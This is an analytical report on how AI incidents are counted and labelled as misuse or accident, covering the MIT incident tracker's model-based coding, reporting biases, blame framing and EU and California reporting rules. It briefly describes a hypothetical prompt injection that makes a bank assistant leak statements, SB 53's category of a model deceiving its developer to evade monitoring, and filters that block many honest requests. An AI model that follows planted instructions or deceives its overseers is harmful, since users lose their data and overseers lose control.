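Human annotators are slow, and CSET had covered only a little over 200 incidents when Hoffmann began her work. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database. The results appear in the MIT AI Incident Tracker.

The tool sends each incident to a Claude Sonnet model twice. In the first request, the model reads all the reports about the incident, summarises them, identifies the harms, and assigns a risk domain and codes for entity, intent and timing. In the second, it rates how severe the harms were. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision and a confidence rating for each incident, so people can look up why the model coded an incident as intentional.

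The model rates severity using only structured information about the harms. Mylius removed the original commentary from this stage because it had contributed to wrong classifications. But the model codes intent in the first request, which still includes the commentary. A columnist who accuses a landlord of "weaponising" an algorithm might therefore influence the intent code without reporting any new evidence about the landlord.

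Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. He gave no equivalent figure for intent and advised treating patterns in the data as illustrative until further study. The quality of the source material also limits the tool. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident View* page, reporting is voluntary and reports vary in quality, reliability and detail.

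### Why so many incidents are "AI, intentional"

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives totals for 988 incidents coded in this way.

| Entity | Incidents | Intent | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 699 | Unintentional | 560 |
| Human | 281 | Intentional | 416 |
| Other | 8 | Other | 12 |

The page doesn't show how many incidents have each combination of codes, but at least 127 must be "AI, intentional", because "human" and "other" together have only 289 incidents. The number is higher if any of the human incidents were unintentional. If a tenth were, it would be at least 155.

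At least 30% of the intentional incidents are coded as caused mainly by an AI system. In most of these cases, the AI system probably had no harmful aims of its own. The same coding puts 193 incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation and another 84 under disinformation, surveillance and influence, and the goal in incidents like these is usually a person's.

A better explanation is that the model answers the two questions about different parties. A deepfake scam fits the definitions of both entities, because "AI" includes a system "generating harmful content" and "human" includes the improper use of AI systems. If the news story focuses on the fake video, the model may choose "AI" as the main cause, then choose "intentional" because the scammer expected to make money. Each answer is defensible, but together they seem to describe an AI system that intended to defraud someone.

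Deliberate business decisions could produce the same combination. Only 283 of the 988 incidents are in the domain of malicious actors and misuse, so at least 133 of the intentional ones are in other domains. Given a story about an algorithm that raises rents, the model might label the algorithm as the cause and the landlord's pursuit of profit as the goal. The model may also have simply misclassified some incidents. Reading the stored justifications for these incidents would show how often each explanation applies.

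Until someone does this, researchers should be careful when combining the two codes. Searching for incidents coded both "human" and "intentional" would miss at least 135 of the 416 intentional cases. Searching for "intentional" alone would return all 416, but it wouldn't show whose goal each incident served.

### Testing the coding on ten incidents

The tracker's team has tested whether language models' codes match people's. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded ten incidents, using the same instructions as the models and only the evidence in the reports. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus codes. The team compared these with the codes from eight models, including the one the tracker was already using.

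All eight models comfortably beat the human baseline on the causal codes, each agreeing with the consensus more often than the reviewers had agreed with each other. The team calls this the easiest of the five classification tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs an average of 94% of the time across the tasks.

The causal score reveals little about how well coders agree on intent, because it pools their ratings of entity, intent and timing across ten incidents. Timing was coded "post-deployment" in 97% of the 988 incidents, so coders are likely to agree on it. Suppose two coders agree on timing in all ten cases, on the entity in eight and on intent in only five. Their pooled score would be 23 out of 30, or 77%, even though they disagree about intent half the time.

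The score also doesn't correct for agreement by chance. If two people coded incidents without reading them, choosing each answer as often as it appears in the 988 incidents, they would agree on intent about 50% of the time and on timing about 94% of the time. Their pooled score would be around 67%.

A model can also beat the human baseline while matching the consensus less often than either reviewer does. Suppose the reviewers agreed on 24 of the 30 ratings and settled the other six by adopting three answers from each reviewer. Each reviewer would then match the consensus on 27 ratings, but a model would need to match it on only 25 to beat the baseline of 24.

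The team acknowledges that the sample was small and plans a larger study, holding back some incidents to check later versions. It also suggests letting models score the relevance of several domains instead of choosing one, which would help with mixed cases. The most useful change for intent would be to publish agreement on the intent code separately, preferably corrected for chance.

Even perfect agreement would show only that people and models interpret the same news stories the same way. If a company concealed a warning and no reporter found it, every coder could wrongly label the harm "unintentional".

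### What a public report can show

News stories are better evidence of some people's intent than of others'.

| Question | What a public report often contains | What an investigator could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user mean harm? | What he made, whom he sent it to, and any criminal charge | His prompts, private messages and payments |
| Did a third party plant instructions? | The deployer's statement that someone attacked it | The planted text and the system's logs |
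| Did the developer build the system for harm? | Advertisements, product descriptions and accusations | Design documents, training data and staff testimony |
| Did the deployer know about the harm? | Earlier complaints and press coverage | Dated warnings, test results and minutes of meetings |

A scammer's conduct often reveals his intent, since cloning a stranger's voice to ask her mother for money has to be deliberate. A company's conduct is usually more ambiguous. When a bank misquotes its fees, a customer can't tell whether it was a rare error or a problem that a manager knew about and ignored. Public records therefore tend to be more reliable about malicious outsiders than about what companies knew.

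Atherton and McGregor prefer a primary document, such as a court filing or a company's disclosure, when it clearly establishes the event. They warn that an institution can be reliable about what it did but still protect itself on the question of responsibility, so the best records often combine such documents with independent journalism. They also warn editors against hindsight. A recall in June doesn't prove that the danger was obvious in March, and a coder who assumes it does could mistake an honest error for recklessness.

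Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, suggests a mandatory repository under federal oversight, which could collect validated, first-hand reports. It also proposes linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems, which can list each system's purpose and the parties responsible for it. A purpose that an agency registered before anything went wrong is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards. If a welfare department had registered its software to flag cases for staff to check, then sent out demands without checks, a coder could see the difference without guessing what officials were thinking.

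## How many recorded incidents are deliberate misuse

The MIT tracker's automated coding classifies the harm as intentional in about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and roughly a third involve what the tracker calls malicious actors. Both shares have been rising. But Hoffmann coded a random sample from the same database by hand and found that most incidents were unintentional. These figures all count press reports, so none measures the share of real-world AI harm that is deliberate.

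### The counts

The AI Incident Database's own site has the smallest and probably oldest set of figures, covering 988 coded incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview*, an earlier edition of its tracker, puts 426 incidents under malicious actors, or 35% of the total, which implies about 1,220 incidents. For incidents from 2025 alone, the malicious-actor share was 57%. The tracker's current edition reports only that about half of incidents are intentional and that malicious actors are the largest of its seven domains.

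Neither edition gives a separate share for 2026. The closest substitute is *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which groups by theme the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July. Scams (27), influence operations (25) and synthetic sexual imagery (12) make up 64 of them.

| Source | Incidents covered | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, undated | 988 | 416 intentional (42%); 283 malicious actors (29%) |
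| MIT AI Risk Repository, earlier edition | About 1,220 | 51% intentional; 426 malicious actors (35%) |
| MIT AI Risk Repository, current edition | Whole database | About half intentional |
| Hoffmann, October 2025 | Random sample of 200 | Fewer than half intentional |
| Atherton, May to July 2026 | 148 newly added | 64 in mostly deliberate themes (43%) |

The jump from 42% to 51% is suspiciously large. If the 988 incidents are an older version of the same collection, about nine in ten of the incidents added later would have to be intentional. It seems more likely that the coding changed too. The MIT AI Risk Repository plans to recode every incident with a newer model and revised instructions, so the share could change again even if people's behavior doesn't.

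Atherton's themes give only a rough range for 2026. Groups made up mostly of errors, such as invented citations in court filings and robotaxis that drove where they shouldn't, account for 37 incidents, and mixed groups account for 47. The themes also don't sort cleanly by intent. For example, the influence-operations group includes a case in which Gemini and Grok misidentified a genuine war photograph. The deliberate share of the batch is probably between 40% and 75%, which is compatible with "about half" but too wide to show whether the rise has continued.

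### Why "intentional" and "malicious actor" give different totals

In the earlier edition, the two shares differ by 16 points, or almost 200 incidents. The tracker codes intent separately from an incident's domain, and malicious actors are only one of the seven domains.

An incident can therefore be intentional and still belong to another domain. Landlords deliberately using software to raise rents could be classified under socioeconomic harms, and an attack that leaks a bank customer's statements under privacy and security.

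The malicious-actor domain is also broader than its name suggests. Of its 426 incidents, 329 (77%) are in the subdomain "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", which the AI Incident Database defines to include plagiarism and humiliating or sexual images. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay could be counted in the same subdomain as a gang that clones voices. Hoffmann mentions homework as a non-malicious misuse and leaves it out of her analysis.

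The malicious-actor share is still the better estimate of deliberate misuse, because it leaves out most cases where a business foresaw that its decision would harm people. But it also includes apps that developers built for abuse, so it isn't a count of misuse in the strict sense of use against the developer's wishes.

### Why Hoffmann's sample points the other way

Hoffmann linked 89 of her 200 incidents to AI failures. In another 48, she could tell that somebody meant harm but not whether it was misuse or harm by design. Those 48 alone make up 24% of the sample, so the deliberate share is between about a quarter and half.

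That is less of a conflict than it seems. A random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If 51% of the incidents in the whole database were intentional, another sample of that size could easily contain only 46%, which would make most of its incidents unintentional. Her result doesn't conflict with the 42% from the smaller MIT set.

The dates matter more when people compare her sample with the 57% figure, because that figure covers only incidents from 2025, while she sampled the whole database. When she published in October 2025, the database held more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added that year. Even if she drew the sample just before publishing, less than a quarter of it would have come from those additions.

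The results also differ because the definitions of intentional harm differ. Suppose the hypothetical bank's sales director foresees defaults but doesn't want them. The harm is intentional under a literal reading of the tracker's definition, but Hoffmann would probably call it integration harm, which she counts as unintentional.

The two methods also treat doubtful cases differently. Hoffmann counts them as unintentional by default. The tracker's model can label unclear intent "other", but did so for only 12 of the 988 incidents. CSET's annotators, in the first taxonomy they applied to the database, chose "unclear" for 24 of 100. It seems more likely that the model assigns an intent in cases people would mark unclear than that it had better evidence. Hoffmann's rule makes the intentional share too low if companies hide what they knew. The model's labeling of unclear cases could make the share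 too high or too low, depending on how journalists describe the incidents.

### The link to generative AI

Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, face recognition and content moderation were the systems that appeared most often in the database. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that deepfake video has since outnumbered all three combined. Tools that make images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Between 2021 and 2025, the shares of incidents coded as intentional and as caused by humans both rose every year, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell.

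These changes are probably connected. Face-recognition systems mostly do harm by picking the wrong person, while voice-cloning tools mostly do harm when they work and someone uses them to deceive. If products like voice cloning spread faster than products like face recognition, the share of incidents that are intentional will rise even if the users of each product behave as before.

Some of the new incidents may be familiar crimes now committed with AI. In early 2026, scammers reportedly sent AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to two households in Florida and asked for money for the vet. A scammer could have done the same with an edited photograph, and the case wouldn't have been an AI incident. The database's editors are supposed to leave out harm that would have happened in much the same way without AI, but news stories seldom contain enough information to check this.

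The spread of these tools also makes it harder to say who intended the harm. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, according to Booth of TIME. Atherton told the magazine that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, reporters name the platform's owner but not the tool that made the scam. Without the tool's name, nobody can check whether its developer prohibited or encouraged such use.

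### Has misuse really grown?

Booth writes that reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022. That is a large increase, but several things other than a rise in misuse could have contributed to it.

Misuse makes up a rising share of recorded incidents, but the number of failures can grow at the same time. Suppose a database records 100 incidents in 2022, of which 20 are malicious, and 280 in 2025, of which 160 are malicious. The malicious share rises from 20% to 57%, but the number of non-malicious incidents also rises, from 80 to 120.

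#### What the news leaves out

Self-driving cars are a rare case where press reports can be compared with official records, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for January 2019 to February 2025. The AI Incident Database had at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of crashes in the database in a given month is therefore almost no help in estimating how many there were.

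*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an incident has to pass through several filters to reach a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it. A shocking chatbot reply that spreads online passes these filters easily, but a credit model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where few journalists write in English, probably doesn't.

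The same difficulty would apply to the bank's loans. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Timeline* shows at most three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. Hoffmann likewise suspects that the database underrepresents integration harm compared with misuse, which has driven much of the recent public debate.

Misuse goes unreported too. Scam victims may be ashamed to come forward, and many people don't know that a fake image of them exists. The press may miss a larger share of failures than of scams, but nobody has measured both.

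Failures may also reach the database later. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving-car incidents and a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. A few very late reports can raise a mean a lot, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that deepfakes will at first make up too large a share of the newest year's incidents. The 57% for 2025 could fall as later reports arrive.

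Publicity about deepfakes probably also leads to more reporting of them, and so to more incidents in the AI Incident Database, which can itself generate publicity. In 2026 the database published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found deepfake fraud happening on an industrial scale.

#### One campaign or many incidents

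Counts also depend on what editors look for and how they divide up what they find. While working on the May to July 2026 batch, Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents came from Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 influence operations. Without those 15, the three mostly deliberate themes would make up 37% of the batch instead of 43%. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. The same applies to the increase from the 109 incidents that another *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) by Atherton covers for the previous three months.

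Merging has the opposite effect. By one estimate, Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour during the scandal of early 2026. An editor could reasonably record all of them as one incident, which would count the same as a single phone call made with a cloned voice.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news stories automatically, is more likely to count one event as several incidents. It held 9,218 incidents when the AI Incident Database held 1,460. The monitor groups stories within a moving four-day window, so an article about a lawsuit six months after a death can become a separate incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. The same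 search of the AI Incident Database found 12 entries for 2025, but some summarised patterns of harm rather than single cases. The 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, according to an estimate by the language model that assessed them.

### Adjusting for use

Even a perfect count of incidents would rise if more people used AI. To separate this effect from an increase in danger, Mengesha and colleagues divide the harm by an estimate of exposure, the number of opportunities for that harm to occur.

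Their main example concerns malfunction. They estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every company's chatbots. Allowing for that uncertainty, their model gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

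The method works much less well for deliberate harm. Attackers don't disclose whom they target, and failed attacks usually go unreported, so there is no good figure to divide by. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't determine a trend for deepfake scams or for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. They found one for voice-clone fraud only by dividing by a broad population instead of the number of people fraudsters had targeted.

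Abraham and colleagues tried another approach with 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured exposure by the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the programming site GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight. They also adjusted for public attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake". The raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series stepped up in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

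This is some evidence that publicity and the spread of tools don't explain the whole increase, but it isn't strong, because a scammer who pays for a commercial app leaves no trace on GitHub. If such apps spread faster than the bookmarks, the adjustment would be too small. Abraham and colleagues say that they describe patterns in reporting, not the true rate of incidents.

Dividing incidents by the wrong quantity can make misuse appear to be disappearing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, compares the number of lawsuits over frontier AI with what businesses spend on access to AI models. Since 2023, lawsuits have roughly tripled while spending has grown 25-fold, so the number of lawsuits per dollar is about 12% of what it was. This decline might reassure an insurer of corporate customers, but the ratio is a poor measure of fraud. A gang that clones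 voices with a consumer app hardly affects business spending, and its victims may have nobody to sue.

### What developers' threat reports add

AI companies can see misuse that never reaches the news. Mengesha and colleagues cite data from Anthropic on 793 confirmed threat actors who broke its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor asked for help with about 15 hacking techniques. OpenAI and Google have also reported attempts to use their models for phishing, influence operations and fixing faulty malware.

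Incident databases seem to contain few cyberattacks. Most of the recent malicious-actor incidents in the MIT tracker are frauds, scams or targeted attacks. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for AI-enabled data breaches at large financial companies and found one entry for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year.

Anthropic counted people or groups who misused its models, whether or not they succeeded, while the database counts reported harms and near misses. One hacker might break into 20 companies or none, so 793 threat actors can't be converted into a number of incidents. Threat reports also can't show what share of AI harm is deliberate, because companies compile them by looking for misuse and leave out ordinary malfunctions. A company that hired more investigators would probably find more misuse even if the true amount stayed the same.

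Developers could still help provide the denominator that outside researchers lack. If a company regularly checked a random sample of accounts and published how many it checked and how many were being used to cause harm, outsiders could track the rate of detected misuse from year to year without relying on what journalists chose to cover.

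## How the misuse and accident labels shape blame, reporting and regulation

The label given to an AI harm can affect whom people blame for it, which authority hears about it and what a government does to prevent the next one. When developers publish threat reports, they call what they find "misuse", which is usually accurate but also suits them, because it directs attention to the customer. "Accident" can suit a company too, since many people take it to mean that nobody was at fault.

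### Who gets the blame

In its answer to the *Raine* lawsuit, OpenAI listed misuse among its defences, which emphasised what a teenager had done with ChatGPT rather than how ChatGPT had replied.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objected to using either label for existential risks ("x-risk"), such as human extinction. He argued that "accident" absolves the people who develop and deploy AI, because it suggests an unpredictable event when the risk was obvious and they didn't take it seriously enough. "Misuse", he argued, suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world, which hardly anyone wants to do. He considered most of the danger structural and expected cases between the two, in which people deploy AI recklessly or negligently because they are willing to accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

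Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that "accident" often invites blame when a company has sold a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural", rather than "accident", sounded as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that blaming companies makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

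One commenter suggested replacing "accident" with a harsher word, "recklessness", but another, Rob Bensinger, objected that a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was about somebody else.

Steven Byrnes, also replying to Krueger, pointed out that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Much of it, however, went to the plant's operators. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the conditions they faced. In March 1979 a relief valve at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. This was a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, and they were misled by the tank they used to infer it. Managers had also known for weeks about problems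 with the pipe whose repair set off the emergency. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on "human error".

Elish calls the operators' position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person closest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

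She sees the same pattern in the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The first headlines said that a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Then a video was released that showed the safety driver looking down just before the impact, and coverage turned to the driver. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. Federal investigators released their preliminary report on the software and the disabled braking two months later.

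The driver was partly to blame, since she was supposed to be watching the road. But Elish cites decades of research showing that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs intervention and then taking over in an emergency. Uber had given her a job that few people could do well for hours at a time.

The way regulators define a malfunction can also create a moral crumple zone. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then makes a fatal mistake, the only failure to record is the pilot's. Elish applies this to Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Someone classifying AI incidents could make the same mistake by checking only whether the system met its specification.

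Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons. The technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A sudden, public failure with a person at the controls is much more likely to produce a scapegoat.

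### Experiments on blame

In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues tested whether the wording of a news story changes whom readers blame. They randomly assigned 999 people to read one of three stories about a driver who hit and killed a pedestrian. Readers then divided the blame, chose a punishment for the driver and rated ways to make roads safer. The stories are reprinted in BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a guide for journalists based on the study.

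| Story | How it describes the death | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian-focused** | A "fatal accident" in which a car struck a man "wearing dark clothing" | More blame for the pedestrian |
| **Driver-focused** | A "fatal crash" in which a driver struck a man with his car | More blame for the driver, and 30% less for the pedestrian |
| **Thematic** | The driver-focused story, plus the city's rising death toll and the road's high speeds and missing streetlights | More support for safer roads |

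The study shows that fairly small editorial choices matter, but it didn't isolate the effect of the word "accident". The driver-focused story also dropped the mention of dark clothing, named the driver as the person who acted and changed the headline. Any of these changes could account for part of the 30%. The dark clothing is a fact about the crash as well as a choice of words, and a reader could reasonably think it relevant.

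The thematic story is probably the most useful model for people who write about AI. It still mentioned the driver but added facts about the road, and readers became more willing to change the road. A report on the hypothetical bank's misquoted overdraft fee could mention that the bank had never tested its assistant, or that three other banks had made the same mistake that year. The experiment didn't include stories about AI, however, so the size of any effect there is a guess.

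In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether person or machine. If both had, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

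Both the safety driver and the car made mistakes in the Tempe crash, so the experiment suggests that the public would have blamed the driver heavily even without the video. The 2025 verdict in *Benavides*, which put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and one-third on Tesla, is consistent with the experiment, although the jury may simply have weighed the evidence well. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would underreact to faults in partly automated cars, and suggested that regulators might have to set safety rules instead of relying on lawsuits.

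### One leak, three reporting routes

The label also affects who finds out about an incident. Suppose the bank is in the EU, and hidden instructions in a complaint make its AI assistant leak a customer's account statements. Staff could reasonably describe this as a malfunction, a crime or a security breach, and each description leads to a different set of rules.

| Description | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
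|---|---|---|---|
| **Malfunction** | Nobody under the AI Act, unless the assistant is a high-risk system; then the software company | The market surveillance authority | 15 days in most cases |
| **Crime** | The bank, if it suspects that money is the proceeds of crime | The national financial intelligence unit | Promptly |
| **Security breach** | The bank | The data protection authority, and the financial supervisor if the incident is major | 72 hours for the first; as little as four hours for the second |

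#### Malfunction

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

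The definition doesn't mention intent, so an attack or a user's misuse can qualify as easily as a software error. The word "indirectly" also matters for people in moral crumple zones. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission gave the example of a system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The provider has to report this even though the doctor made the final decision.

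The bank's assistant only answers customers' questions, so it isn't high-risk and Article 73 doesn't apply. If the bank used it to judge who could repay a loan, the bank would have to tell the software company about a serious incident immediately. The company would then have to decide whether leaking the statements had breached a fundamental-rights obligation. It arguably had, because EU law protects personal data as a fundamental right. But the reporting duty will have little practical effect before December 2027, when the delayed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

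#### Crime

A company that is the victim of a crime can usually report it to the police but generally doesn't have to. Banks, however, must report suspected money laundering. The leak alone might not trigger that duty. The duty could apply if the thief used the statements to empty the customer's account and moved the money through another one, but by then a report would come too late to protect the customer.

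#### Security breach

Data protection law requires much faster reporting. The bank must notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk to the customer is high, the bank must tell her as well.

The EU's rules on banks' digital resilience set even shorter deadlines. A bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. Under these rules, intent affects whether an incident counts as major. If an incident has affected a critical service, successful malicious and unauthorised access that could cause data loss is enough to make it major. An ordinary fault has to meet at least two other thresholds, such as the number of customers affected or the cost. Whether a leak of one customer's statements counts as major could therefore depend on whether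 the bank calls it an attack or an error.

It is unclear which is right. The attacker sent a complaint, as any member of the public may, and never logged in to anything. A lawyer could argue either that he had no unauthorised access or that he gained it through the assistant.

These duties can overlap, and calling the leak a malfunction doesn't cancel the 72-hour deadline. But the first description affects who sees the case. If a clerk logs it as "assistant sent the wrong document", it may go to the people who fix wrong answers, and three days could pass before the security team hears about it.

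### What developers of the largest models must report

The EU AI Act separately requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

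California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

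In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a normal limit of 72 hours.

The laws therefore differ on which labels matter. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, a company that has signed the EU code should report a serious breach within five days. California wouldn't require a report for the theft alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so SB 53's loss-of-control category wouldn't cover that attack either.

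Most misuse also falls outside SB 53, whose catastrophic risks involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A fraudster's scam letters, for example, would not qualify. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so even a far more destructive version might not qualify.

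None of these laws clearly covers the bank's loans, which involved no breach, crime or error. Regulators who relied only on mandatory incident reports might never learn about the loans, although they would hear about leaks within days.

### Limits on access and the cost to honest users

When officials call a harm "misuse", the natural response is to keep the tool away from people who would abuse it. Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain of three stages: someone obtains the capabilities, that person uses them in a way that does harm, and other people respond. Limits on access apply at the first stage. They include identity checks, filters, and keeping a model on the developer's servers instead of releasing it for download. Anderljung and Hazell think such limits are warranted if the potential harm is high, other measures aren't enough, and the developer can target the limits well.

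The last condition is hard to meet for anything that honest people also do. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests for business letters a month, one in 1,000 of them from a fraudster, and a filter refuses 90% of the fraudsters and 10% of everyone else. It blocks 900 scam letters and 99,900 honest ones, or 111 honest letters for each scam letter. If it refused only 1% of honest requests, it would still block about 11 honest letters for each scam letter.

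In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that better filters often can't prevent misuse. Their essay "AI safety is not a model property," published in *AI as Normal Technology*, uses phishing as its main example. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The text is harmless, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of refusing phishing emails.

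Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation. Even if a model never wrote anything false, a propagandist could use its accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context. This requires no jailbreak, so stronger safeguards against jailbreaks wouldn't help. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where the attacker uses the output. For phishing, those are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which also work on emails that people write.

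They allow exceptions for content such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, so a model should refuse to make it. They first included non-consensual intimate images too, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured consented. A developer can still have a model refuse to produce any nudes because the loss to honest users is tolerable, whereas refusing to write any emails would harm those users far more.

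These exceptions bring their position closer to their critics'. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system, and that ruling out either is unhelpful. Part of the disagreement comes from two traditions of safety work. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast traditional engineers, who assess a system in the setting where people will use it, with researchers on the most advanced models, who mostly look at dangers that don't depend on one application. For example, a self-driving car's safety depends on roads and weather, but it is worth testing whether a model can explain how to make a bomb before anyone knows who will ask.

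Narayanan and Kapoor also note an advantage of hosting a model over releasing it openly. A company that hosts its own model can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which nobody can do when people download the model, and may be able to match those requests to a real attack. This history is much better evidence of a user's intent than a single request for a polite letter.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" suggests judging a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people could already do. It found that open models added little risk when used to find software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk when used to make non-consensual intimate images. Models have become much better at hacking since 2024, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison before relying on the first finding.

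In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan object that government limits on release burden the companies that make a tool and its honest users, even though other people do the harm. They also doubt that the limits would last, because they estimate that openly available AI models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the effort on resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their computer systems.

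A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to fix those weaknesses. The essay accepts that short-term restrictions might help and that the US government has a poor record of investing in resilience. The argument against limiting access is much weaker if nobody funds resilience.

Developers may still bear some responsibility for misuse even if the defences against it are moved outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to treat safety as a property of the model partly because it would make liability simple. A company would pay if its safeguards failed and owe nothing otherwise. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of misuse, since they profit from good uses, but they know of no legal tool that would enforce this.

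### Testing for malfunctions and assessing side effects

A harm labelled "malfunction" usually leads to testing, technical standards and repairs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers the main responsibility for accidents, with regulation where market pressure isn't enough. The safety methods are familiar from other machines and software. Circuit breakers stop a system that passes a safety limit, fail-safes put it into a harmless state when something breaks, and the principle of least privilege limits each part of a system to the access it needs.

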